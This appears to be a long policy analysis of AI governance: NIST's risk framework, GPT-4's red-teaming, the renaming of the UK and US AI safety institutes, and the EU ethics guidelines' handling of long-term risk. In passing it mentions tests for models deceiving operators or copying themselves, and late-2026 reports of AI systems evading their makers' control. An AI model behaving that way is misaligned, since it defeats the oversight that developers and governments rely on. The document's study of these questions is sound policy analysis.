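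Mapping starts with the system's purposes. The company can truthfully write that it built the assistant for office work, study and programming, but the danger comes from a use nobody intended. Under the framework, staff should also anticipate risks from use "beyond intended use", so a careful team would include pathogens in its list. The team must then record the likelihood and size of each harm, using evidence such as past uses, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. There have been no AI-made epidemics, so the team has no past cases to count. One expert might put the yearly chance of a million-death outbreak at one in a thousand, which means a thousand expected deaths a year, while another might put it at one in a million, which means one. The framework does not settle which figure the company should use. After mapping, the company makes an initial decision on whether to go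 ahead.

The framework's Measure function has the strongest instructions. The company should begin with its most significant risks, write down any it can't measure, and bring in assessors who did not build the system. Before deployment, it should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. However, the company has to design the test itself. It might give two groups of novices the same planning task, let only one group use the model, and have virologists score the results without knowing which group produced them. If the model raised the success rate from 5% to 8%, the company would still have to decide whether that was a small gain or an alarming one.

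Under Manage, the company decides whether to proceed, and must have a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. It could not do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. The company should also document the remaining risk to businesses that buy the system and to its end users, but these groups would not include most victims of an epidemic.

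Finally, the stopping passage is clear that a company should stop safely if a catastrophic risk is "present", until the risk is sufficiently controlled. But the company itself decides whether such a risk is present and when the control is sufficient. The 2024 Profile adds a warning about biological weapons and advice to set release thresholds in advance, but it doesn't give a number to use as a threshold.

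The framework would thus force a conscientious company to write down judgements it might otherwise avoid and attach an executive's name to them, but it would do little about a company that made those judgements carelessly.

### GPT-4 against the framework

OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks after version 1.0 of the framework came out. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compared OpenAI's account of its preparations with the framework's four functions. The think tank added that it was not saying OpenAI had applied the framework.

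OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to red-team the model. Among other things, they tested whether it would help someone produce a harmful pathogen and whether it could make plans to gain power for itself. The federation classed OpenAI's choice of areas to investigate under Map, and the red-teaming and some automated scoring of things like hate speech under Measure. Manage consisted mainly of further training, in which OpenAI adjusted the model towards answers that human raters preferred. The comparison includes no example for Govern.

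OpenAI's process fitted the framework reasonably well, but the results were mixed. The released model would still write a program to calculate attractiveness from a person's gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for signs of dangerous independence, said its testing was insufficient for many reasons. A developer could evidently follow most of the framework's recommendations and still not know whether its model was safe enough, because the framework does not specify how safe a model must be.

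The Federation of American Scientists gave four examples of guidance that NIST could make clearer or more concrete. NIST advises companies to evaluate the cost of failures "regularly", without saying how often or how much failure is too much. It asks them to understand the settings in which they will deploy a system, which for GPT-4 include a large part of the economy. It also asks whether a system achieves its intended purpose, but OpenAI could not have listed the purposes people would find for GPT-4. NIST counts explainability and interpretability among the core features of trustworthy AI, but nobody knew how far GPT-4's explanations of its own answers reflected its internal workings.

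The federation considered the missing standards part of the framework's design, since NIST never meant to prescribe risk tolerance and companies can exceed the minimum. It proposed building on the framework with more congressional funding for NIST, concrete metrics, and shared test facilities for the most advanced models.

### Objections, and how well the replies answer them

The most obvious objection is that the framework is voluntary, so a company that ignored the passage on stopping would break no law. Tabassi acknowledged in the TIME interview that it is very hard to measure how organisations use a voluntary tool. She could name one large user, Microsoft, which said it had aligned its internal practices with the framework.

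A deeper problem is that developers set their own risk tolerance, a choice Tabassi called "risk appetite". It makes sense for a bank to decide how much to lose on bad loans, because it is mostly risking its own money. But when a developer decides how much risk of an epidemic to accept, it gets the revenue, while almost all of the harm would fall on strangers. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, raised the same objection without epidemics in mind. In its comment on the second draft, it wanted the communities that an AI system affects to have power over the decisions. Neither the ethics camp nor the catastrophe camp got what it wanted on this point.

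The emphasis on context of use drew criticism from the beginning. In 2021 Brown told NIST that a company should not have to know a system's use for certain before it can calculate risk, and cited the European Commission's proposal as an example of this mistake. Another Berkeley submission that year, by Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues, called intended uses necessary but "not sufficient" for finding important risks. NIST partly addressed these criticisms in version 1.0, which covers misuse, other possible uses, and models from outside suppliers, and does not sort systems into classes by purpose as the EU proposal did. But NIST still describes risk tolerance as specific to the application and use case, which gives little guidance on a model with thousands of uses.

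Defenders have three replies. The first is that the framework gave everybody shared terms, or what Tabassi called "an interoperable lexicon". This is true, and NIST worked at it. The second draft has a table that matches each of the seven characteristics to its counterpart in the OECD principles, the proposed EU law and Trump's 2020 order. But the shared terms help less with catastrophic risk than they seem to. Although "safe" matches across all four documents, none of them used the word chiefly for mass casualties or loss of control.

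The second reply is that NIST could add detail later through profiles, and it did. The Generative AI Profile partly answers the objection about thresholds by telling companies to set them, but it appeared 20 months after ChatGPT's release. NIST would probably have taken even longer if it had started from nothing, though including the Berkeley group's supplement in the 2023 framework could have avoided most of the delay.

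The last reply is that voluntary guidance can turn into law, as the Berkeley researchers had predicted, and here the record is mixed.

### Which texts the newer laws and company policies use

Some state laws have given the framework legal weight. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, made following the framework part of a possible legal defence for companies whose systems make important decisions about people. Texas did something similar in 2025, and its law names the Generative AI Profile. A Montana law of the same year requires operators to consider the framework when an AI system controls critical infrastructure. Only the Montana law comes close to addressing catastrophic risk. Colorado's is mainly about discrimination, and the Texas law mostly forbids particular harmful uses.

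Laws written for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, rely on NIST's framework much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and NIST's framework counts as one, but the law does not require them to adopt it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, closely follows California's approach.

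California's lawmakers also defined catastrophic risk, which NIST had left undefined. They defined it as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control, and NIST had dropped the second of these dangers from the Profile. Under the binding law, each developer still defines the thresholds at which its own models could pose such a risk, a weakness that critics had also found in the NIST framework. However, developers must now publish their thresholds, and the state can penalise them for breaking their own rules.

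This arrangement drew most directly on the companies' own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic based its rising safety levels on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. This commitment matches NIST's passage on stopping but adds what that passage lacked, a threshold that the company sets in advance.

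In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's policy already specified the safeguards that finding required. A company with only NIST's 2023 framework would have had to decide on the safeguards itself while the model was waiting for release.

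NIST had moved towards this approach too. In July 2024 its AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, in which it starts from a model's dangerous capabilities and asks developers to estimate the threat before building the model. The institute wrote the guidance as a separate document and did not try to fit it into the framework's four functions. Even inside NIST, the people working on catastrophic misuse seem to have found the older structure of limited use for the detailed work.

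NIST is now revising the framework for other reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. According to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a new version is in progress. All three subjects belong to the ethics side of the document, and the plan did not tell NIST to remove references to catastrophic risk.

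## Legitimacy: whether frontier-risk bodies gained from ethics and standards institutions

NIST's framework helped get catastrophic risk into official guidance, but it left companies to judge their own models. Late in 2023 the American and British governments each set up a public body to test frontier models. Such a body starts out weak because no law requires companies to show it their models, foreign governments do not have to believe its results, and the next government can close it. To last, it needs legitimacy, which here means acceptance by industry, other governments and both main parties.

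If the earlier ethics and standards work helped, a new body should gain this acceptance more easily inside an established institution than on its own. The US and UK allow a rough comparison, because the US put its AI Safety Institute inside NIST, while the UK created a separate unit alongside its existing ethics and AI offices.

### A new British unit beside the old offices

British ministers wrote in the National AI Strategy of September 2021 that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The Office for AI was to coordinate the government's assessment of long-term AI safety, and officials were to work with defence and national security staff on preventing catastrophic risks.

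So Britain had the kind of channel that the "helped" claim describes. The next major document, the white paper of 29 March 2023, came out two weeks after GPT-4. In it, ministers proposed five principles similar to the OECD's and asked existing regulators to apply them without any new law. They listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among several unlikely but severe risks for a central team to watch, but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models.

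The white paper partly recognised a gap in its design. A financial regulator would look at a bank's use of a model and a health regulator at a hospital's, but neither would be responsible for examining the model itself.

The unit that eventually took on that job began with a broader remit than safety. The government announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, based on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, and gave it £100 million in April. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) lists two purposes beside safety research: finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Safety became the main focus under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair in June. Two months earlier, he had published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". The unit became the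 Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and on 2 November 2023 ministers turned its safety work into the AI Safety Institute and left the other two purposes with the science department.

Hogarth mostly cited a lack of staff to explain the new unit. He wrote in his progress reports that the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He ran the taskforce as a start-up and hired from universities and AI companies. His advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was Rishi Sunak's representative for the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. No board member came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

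Sunak, then prime minister, gave a different reason. In a speech on 26 October 2023 he pointed out that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and argued that governments should not leave them "marking their own homework". He also asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand, so he thought testing had to come before legislation. Both accounts date from 2023, so hindsight did not shape them, but both men were promoting the project at the time.

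The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), makes a more bureaucratic version of the same case. It argues that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, that only governments could run tests requiring secret knowledge, for example about weapons, and that ministers could not regulate well until they understood the technology better. The existing offices did not do this work, but these arguments are not a complaint that ethics staff had obstructed anyone.

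The ethics side did get a place in the plan. The institute was to begin with four kinds of tests:

- whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons
- its effects on society, including bias, privacy and manipulation
- how easily somebody could break its safeguards
- whether it showed abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

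The second item lists the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation among the organisations whose work the institute would build on. Meanwhile, the government disbanded the centre's advisory board in September 2023, renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024, and absorbed the Office for AI into the department. The new institute got a topic and some existing research from these older offices, but very little of its standing.

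The institute's standing came mainly from Sunak's personal backing, its funding and the summit, not from ethics or standards bodies. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Markson reports that the American, Canadian, Singaporean and Japanese governments welcomed the institute, and that the German government was "interestedly taking notice" of it. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. It had campaigned for binding rules on the makers of the most powerful models, so neither main party wanted to scale back what the Conservatives had built.

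AI companies were friendly but slower to act. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early access to their models in June 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most companies had still not let the institute test models before release. Trade unions and civil liberties groups were openly hostile to the summit. More than a hundred signatories, many of them from AI ethics, wrote to Sunak that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting. A separate unit could ignore such critics more easily than one that shared an office with them.

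### An American institute inside a standards agency

The US Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, explained why it was placed in the department in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Kelly had helped lead the work on the order at the White House, so she was partly defending her own design.

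Kelly credited NIST with a strong scientific base and a long record of using research, testing and guidance to inform one another, citing the AI risk framework as an example. She also pointed to NIST's habit of forming consortia. The institute's consortium had 280 members, including frontier labs, universities, civil society groups, and health care and finance companies. It had just launched task forces on biosecurity, safeguards, and adoption of the risk framework and its Generative AI Profile.

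She argued for safety work on commercial grounds: "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". Advocates of trustworthy AI had made almost the same argument since 2019, and she applied it to models that might help somebody build a weapon.

Kelly also said that existing regulators had powers to deal with uses such as a bank's loan decisions, while the institute would look at "the underlying frontier models". It would choose models by their new capabilities, not only by how much computing power their developers had used. The institute had no power to compel anyone, and the reports that Biden's order required from the largest developers were to go to another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Kelly presented this lack of power as an advantage that let the institute stay nimble and cooperate with companies.

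Kelly's account suggests that the ethics work gave the institute only part of its legitimacy. Most of what she praised was NIST's general reputation for measurement, which is more than a century old and unrelated to AI. The trustworthy-AI work after 2019 helped because it had already brought banks, hospitals, civil rights groups and AI companies into the same consultations. Many of them would have had little reason to join a group concerned only with biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

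The placement also caused trouble inside and around NIST. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director about the agency's plans to fund outside AI safety research. They asked how it would choose the recipients and warned that research in this field often relied on its own earlier claims and lacked independent review. The leaders of both parties evidently thought NIST's reputation was worth protecting and that safety researchers might damage it.

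Three months later, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher known for warning about AI takeover. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to extreme risks, would compromise the agency's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so the number of staff involved is unclear. The appointment went ahead in April. Kelly later described Christiano, her head of safety, as one of the inventors of a leading method for training chatbots on human feedback, the kind of scientific credential NIST staff would respect.

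Money was the most practical difficulty. Congress had given NIST a great deal of AI work but little money for it, and the Washington Post found leaking roofs and mould at its laboratories in early 2024. Lawmakers then allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million. Kelly's interviewer put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year.

By the end of 2024 the institute had gained industry support. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August to give it access to new models before and after release, and in October more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked Congress to establish it in law. Support from the political parties was less clear. In July a Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill to establish the institute in law, but Congress did not pass it. That same month the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order, saying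 it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

### The G7 and the OECD principles

In a third kind of placement, seen in international work, governments base a new text on an existing one. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. On 30 October they issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. They described the code as building on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and OECD staff did much of the background work.

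The code's list of risks goes far beyond the 2019 text. Under the code, developers should look for ways a model could help with biological or nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber capabilities, and for models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias and discrimination. Some of this content is more recent, and Kelly remarked that the code had a lot in common with the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023.

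The OECD principles gave the G7 an agreed starting point, and the OECD provided staff. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct. Seven governments agreed within six months on a text that covers self-replicating models, which is quite good evidence that the earlier ethics work helped frontier-risk efforts gain legitimacy with other governments. However, agreement was much easier because the code is voluntary.

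### Four new names in two years

Legitimacy is most useful to an institution when a new government takes power. Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, both governments renamed their bodies and dropped "safety" from every name that contained it.

| Date | Old name | New name | New emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | National security and crime |
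| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Innovation, and demonstrable security risks |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | Measurement, innovation and adoption |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | The president's new word for AI |

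The British change came three days after J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told leaders at a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. He said its work would not change, although its founding plan had included bias.

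Britain dropped the subject it had inherited from the ethics offices but continued research on loss of control. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The American renaming had a more political tone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained in June 2025 that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

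The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included the instruction to NIST, described earlier, to strip three ethics subjects from the risk framework. It also put the renamed centre in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, and called for research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. The administration had singled out the ethics material in NIST's work for removal and promoted much of the rest.

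Bias also remained a subject of policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among Trump's achievements a July 2025 order to keep federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The concern had shifted from software that treats people unfairly because of race or sex, which was NIST's earlier focus, to chatbots that lean to the left.

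NIST then expanded and renamed its AI consortium in May 2026. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists promoting American AI technology among the consortium's new purposes, but one of its six task groups still deals with annotating AI risks. Existing members did not need to reapply, MeriTalk reported, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. The broad membership, which was the most useful contribution of the pre-2023 ethics work, therefore passed to a group with a different purpose.

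The last renaming reflects NIST's switch from "AI" to "SI". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language, and the White House announced it the same day in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. Not all agencies have switched, and some were still using "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

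A NIST notice about "SI-driven uplift" concerns how much ordinary AI models help a user do something dangerous. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean machines that surpass all human abilities, which the notice does not cover.

### Executive Order 14409 and the National Security Agency

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order with more practical effect, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified benchmark for testing AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross it.

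NIST has a minor role in the order. The three departments must consult it, through the commerce secretary, while they build the benchmark, but the order does not list it among those to be consulted when the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered.

The rules for developers are voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. For example, a developer might build a model that is extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in banking software. The developer may ask the government to assess it, and if the NSA's director finds that it is over the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use it. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, so that the owners of vulnerable systems could use the model to repair them first.

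The second model is mediocre at hacking but can coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus. It stays below the threshold because the benchmark measures only cyber skills. A model that tries to escape its developer's control also stays below the threshold, unless it is strong at hacking.

The need for secrecy could explain this order without any collapse in NIST's standing, even though the Action Plan had given NIST's centre the lead less than a year earlier. If a hacking test became public, companies could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn from it. The NSA employs expert hackers and can keep secrets, whereas NIST's strengths are open drafts, public comments and a broad membership, which are of little use for a secret test. Any acceptance NIST had built up was therefore poorly suited to this task.

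NIST's centre kept working on other dangers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test that the centre developed with Scale AI, under an agreement announced in February 2025, before the American institute was first renamed. The test has 600 questions, such as how to synthesise a given substance, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. A Scale executive said that the government chose the subject and that the partnership grew out of contacts with the original AI Safety Institute, so the institute's relationships with industry survived its renaming.

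The centre is in poor shape as an organisation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director would stand in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

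In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre. Industry and some members of both parties have continued to accept it since the Biden administration ended, but it still has no director or legal basis.

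### Whether trust or safety became the target

The American changes have two possible explanations. One is that the language of trust and fairness made frontier work a partisan target, because Biden put civil rights, equity and the testing of dangerous models into one order, and Republicans who disliked the first two rejected the testing as well. The other is that the word "safety" itself became objectionable, and testing survived only where officials could call it security.

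The Republican platform and Lutnick's remark about censorship support the first explanation. The institute mainly tested for cyber and biological risks, so the charge of censorship makes more sense as a complaint about work on misinformation and bias, which the institute's critics associated with the same administration. The institute did have some part in such work, because Biden's order had also told it to write guidance on detecting AI-made content.

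But much of the trust language is still there, and it should have gone first if it had been the main problem. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, still lists the risk framework and a planned profile on "Trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure, though NIST last revised the page the day after Trump's order on the new term. Trump himself signed an order on trustworthy AI in 2020. His administration targeted a few particular subjects and left the general vocabulary alone.

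The later White House texts also object to regulation itself. In the preamble to the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump accuses Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry", and in the order of June 2026 he attacks bureaucratic constraints on developers. A Biden order that never mentioned equity would have drawn the same objections because of its reporting duty. The ethics language probably made repeal more popular with Republican voters, but probably did not cause it.

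The second explanation fits the names better, since three of them lost the word "safety". It also fits the American list of priorities, which officially includes cyber, biological and chemical risks but gives loss of control a much weaker place. Some of that narrowing began before Trump's return, though, since the guidance Kelly's institute issued in July 2024 was already about deliberate misuse.

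Britain is a useful check on both accounts because its institute had never been housed with the ethics offices and its parties had not fought over equity in AI policy. The institute still dropped "safety" from its name and bias from its work, under a centre-left government, so keeping frontier work apart from ethics work did not protect it. The timing, just after Vance's speech, suggests that the British government wanted to stay close to Washington, though Kyle did not give that as his reason. The claim that testing survived only as security is too strong for Britain, where the institute kept funding alignment research and "security" now covers nearly all the original work except bias.

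The American evidence from late 2026 further complicates the second explanation. After reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies in September to join a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence may allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for "safety and security standards". The word "safety" was acceptable again, but it was now used for an arrangement between the White House, the intelligence services and six companies.

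NIST's centre, meanwhile, returned to the agency's usual practice of seeking public comment on draft guidance. In late November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure the help that models give to people with dangerous aims. Anyone can now help design the centre's tests, but the centre no longer publishes its reports on how particular models perform.

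## Dilution: how long-term risk was reduced to a footnote in the EU ethics guidelines

The new testing bodies took little of their standing from the ethics work, but its critics make a more serious charge, that the people who wrote ethics guidelines had a warning about advanced AI in front of them and weakened it. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI is the best case to examine because it published a draft in December 2018 and a final text in April 2019, and several people involved described what happened in between.

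Dilution means the weakening of a concern inside an official text. For example, a committee might draft guidance telling toymakers never to sell a toy with parts small enough to choke a child, but only advise them to bear choking in mind in the final version. If nobody raised choking because the committee had no doctors on it, the problem would be exclusion. If toymakers sponsored a long public debate about responsible play in the hope that parliament would delay a safety law, that would be ethics washing.

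Critics accused the EU group of dilution, exclusion and ethics washing. Anyone can detect dilution by comparing drafts. To show exclusion, one has to know whom the organisers invited and what the guests proposed. Ethics washing is the hardest to prove, because one has to show both a motive and that a law came later than it otherwise would have.

### Fifty-two members and a consensus rule

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association in the group. In slides from March 2019 on the European Parliament's website, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta added the lobbying associations to the companies and counted 26 industry members, exactly half the group. They considered the software company SAP to be represented three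 times, by an employee, by the trade association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

The group worked by consensus, with a vote only as a fallback, so half the seats carried less weight than they would have under majority rule. Smuha, its coordinator, argues that no faction could therefore impose its views on the others. That is true of adding text, but a consensus rule makes it easier to keep a passage out than to keep it in, because a few determined members can block a sentence that most of the others would accept. Members could also refuse to sign and publish a dissenting opinion instead, but none did, including Metzinger.

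People were suspicious of such groups before AI policy existed. The European Commission set up a panel of ethics advisers on biotechnology in 1991, when many Europeans distrusted its plans for genetically engineered crops (Casiraghi, 2023). The next year, a Green member of the European Parliament wrote that many public-interest groups saw the panel as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion".

### The red lines

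Early on, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who led machine-learning research at the online retailer Zalando, were given the job of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list. According to Klöver and Fanta, it included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. *Eine Frage der Ethik*, a report for the German news site ZEIT ONLINE (Hegemann 2019), adds creating an artificial consciousness and letting systems make ethical decisions and act on them without human control.

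So the list mixed products companies could already sell with machines nobody knew how to build. The fights over red lines and long-term risk therefore also overlapped, although different people seem to have led the opposition in each.

By December, much of the list had a softer heading. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns", and the members admitted that they had not agreed how far these were concerns. One chapter said that governments should never score citizens systematically. A few pages later, the draft asked only that any scoring in a limited area, such as schools or driving licences, be transparent and ideally let people opt out.

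The words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the April text. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the industry members had pressed for their removal. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, gave the journalists a similar account. She said that industry dominated the group too much and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

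Metzinger and Pachl's accounts are fairly good evidence. The two members came from different organisations and agreed within days of the event, and the motive is easy to see, since some companies would have lost customers under a ban on face recognition. But both had lost the argument, and nobody from the industry side has confirmed their version.

Metzinger overstates the case when he complains that the final text has no non-negotiable principles left. Smuha quotes a passage in which the group called some rights absolute, such as human dignity. The group added that where a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". But the guidelines did lose their list of forbidden practices. Without it, each developer has to judge whether it must stop, and NIST's later passage on stopping has the same weakness.

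### The passage on longer-term concerns

The last of the five critical concerns in the December draft was headed "Potential longer-term concerns". The members warned that it had been "highly controversial" among them and asked the public for comments. They argued that all current AI can do only particular jobs and needs people to specify its goals, but that worse outcomes become conceivable over a longer period. The probability of these outcomes may look very low today, but the harm could in some cases be very high, so the members thought a sensible approach to risk was to keep them in view and fund research into them.

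Brown later made nearly the same argument to NIST. The European version had odder examples: artificial consciousness, "artificial moral agents" (systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them), and an artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote on consciousness, the members worried mainly about the machines, which might suffer in large numbers and need rights. Only the self-improving system clearly resembles what people now mean by loss of control. The passage never mentioned AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, so the group could not have diluted that half of catastrophic risk.

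Smuha reports that commenters on the draft disagreed more sharply over general intelligence and moral agents than over anything else, much as the group's members had. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 and the final text was due on 20 March, so the group had less than seven weeks to settle this and all the other issues.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
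| Place | A full passage in the main text, with examples | A shorter paragraph in the main text, with the examples in a footnote |
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving general intelligence | The same kinds of system, plus superintelligence |
| Status of the examples | Speculative, but possibly very harmful | Some members take them seriously, and many others find them unrealistic |
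| Advice | Keep them in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Assess the topic regularly |

Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had disappeared completely and left only a hint in a footnote. That overstates the change a little, because a paragraph survived under the old heading. The change fits Smuha's account, in which most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment but disagreed over whether general intelligence and moral agents were examples. In effect, the two sides agreed to keep the category and put its contents in a footnote, so someone who skips the footnotes learns that long-term concerns exist but not what they are. The revision also dropped the call to invest money.

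The group cut other things in those weeks. The European Commission's *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"* (2019), a blog post about the draft, lists ten requirements for trustworthy AI, and the final text has seven. The draft's principle of beneficence, or doing good, had been nearly as contentious as general intelligence, and the group dropped it altogether. Some of the cuts were therefore ordinary editing by a large committee in a hurry. But the members were still arguing about general intelligence at the end, so moving it to a footnote was a deliberate compromise.

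### Who resisted it, and why

According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The journalists do not say who told them this. Their named interviewees included Metzinger, who had wanted the passage, so the claim rests on one report and may come from only one side of the dispute. Smuha supports the general point more firmly, writing that on the most disputed questions, including general intelligence, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups".

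A month later, Floridi defended the guidelines in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He answered critics who found them weak and too general, citing Metzinger among them, but did not discuss the long-term passage. In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, he had already called true AI "utterly implausible" and described worry about a runaway superintelligence as something that distracted comfortable people from the real evils of the world.

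Klöver and Fanta point out that Floridi had recently agreed to join an ethics board at Google, and he disclosed that the company had funded some of his research. These ties are unlikely to explain his view, since his Aeon essay came out three years before the Google board and its argument is philosophical.

Dignum's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts from the view that AI systems are artefacts and that the people who build and use them remain responsible for what they do. That view gives good reason to dislike a passage on artificial moral agents, because talk of machines with their own morals gives companies an excuse. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works on AI risk, is much less charitable to Dignum. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) cites his October 2023 panel debate with her as a typical case of counterarguments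 that collapse when examined. He was her opponent in that debate, so this is one side's judgment.

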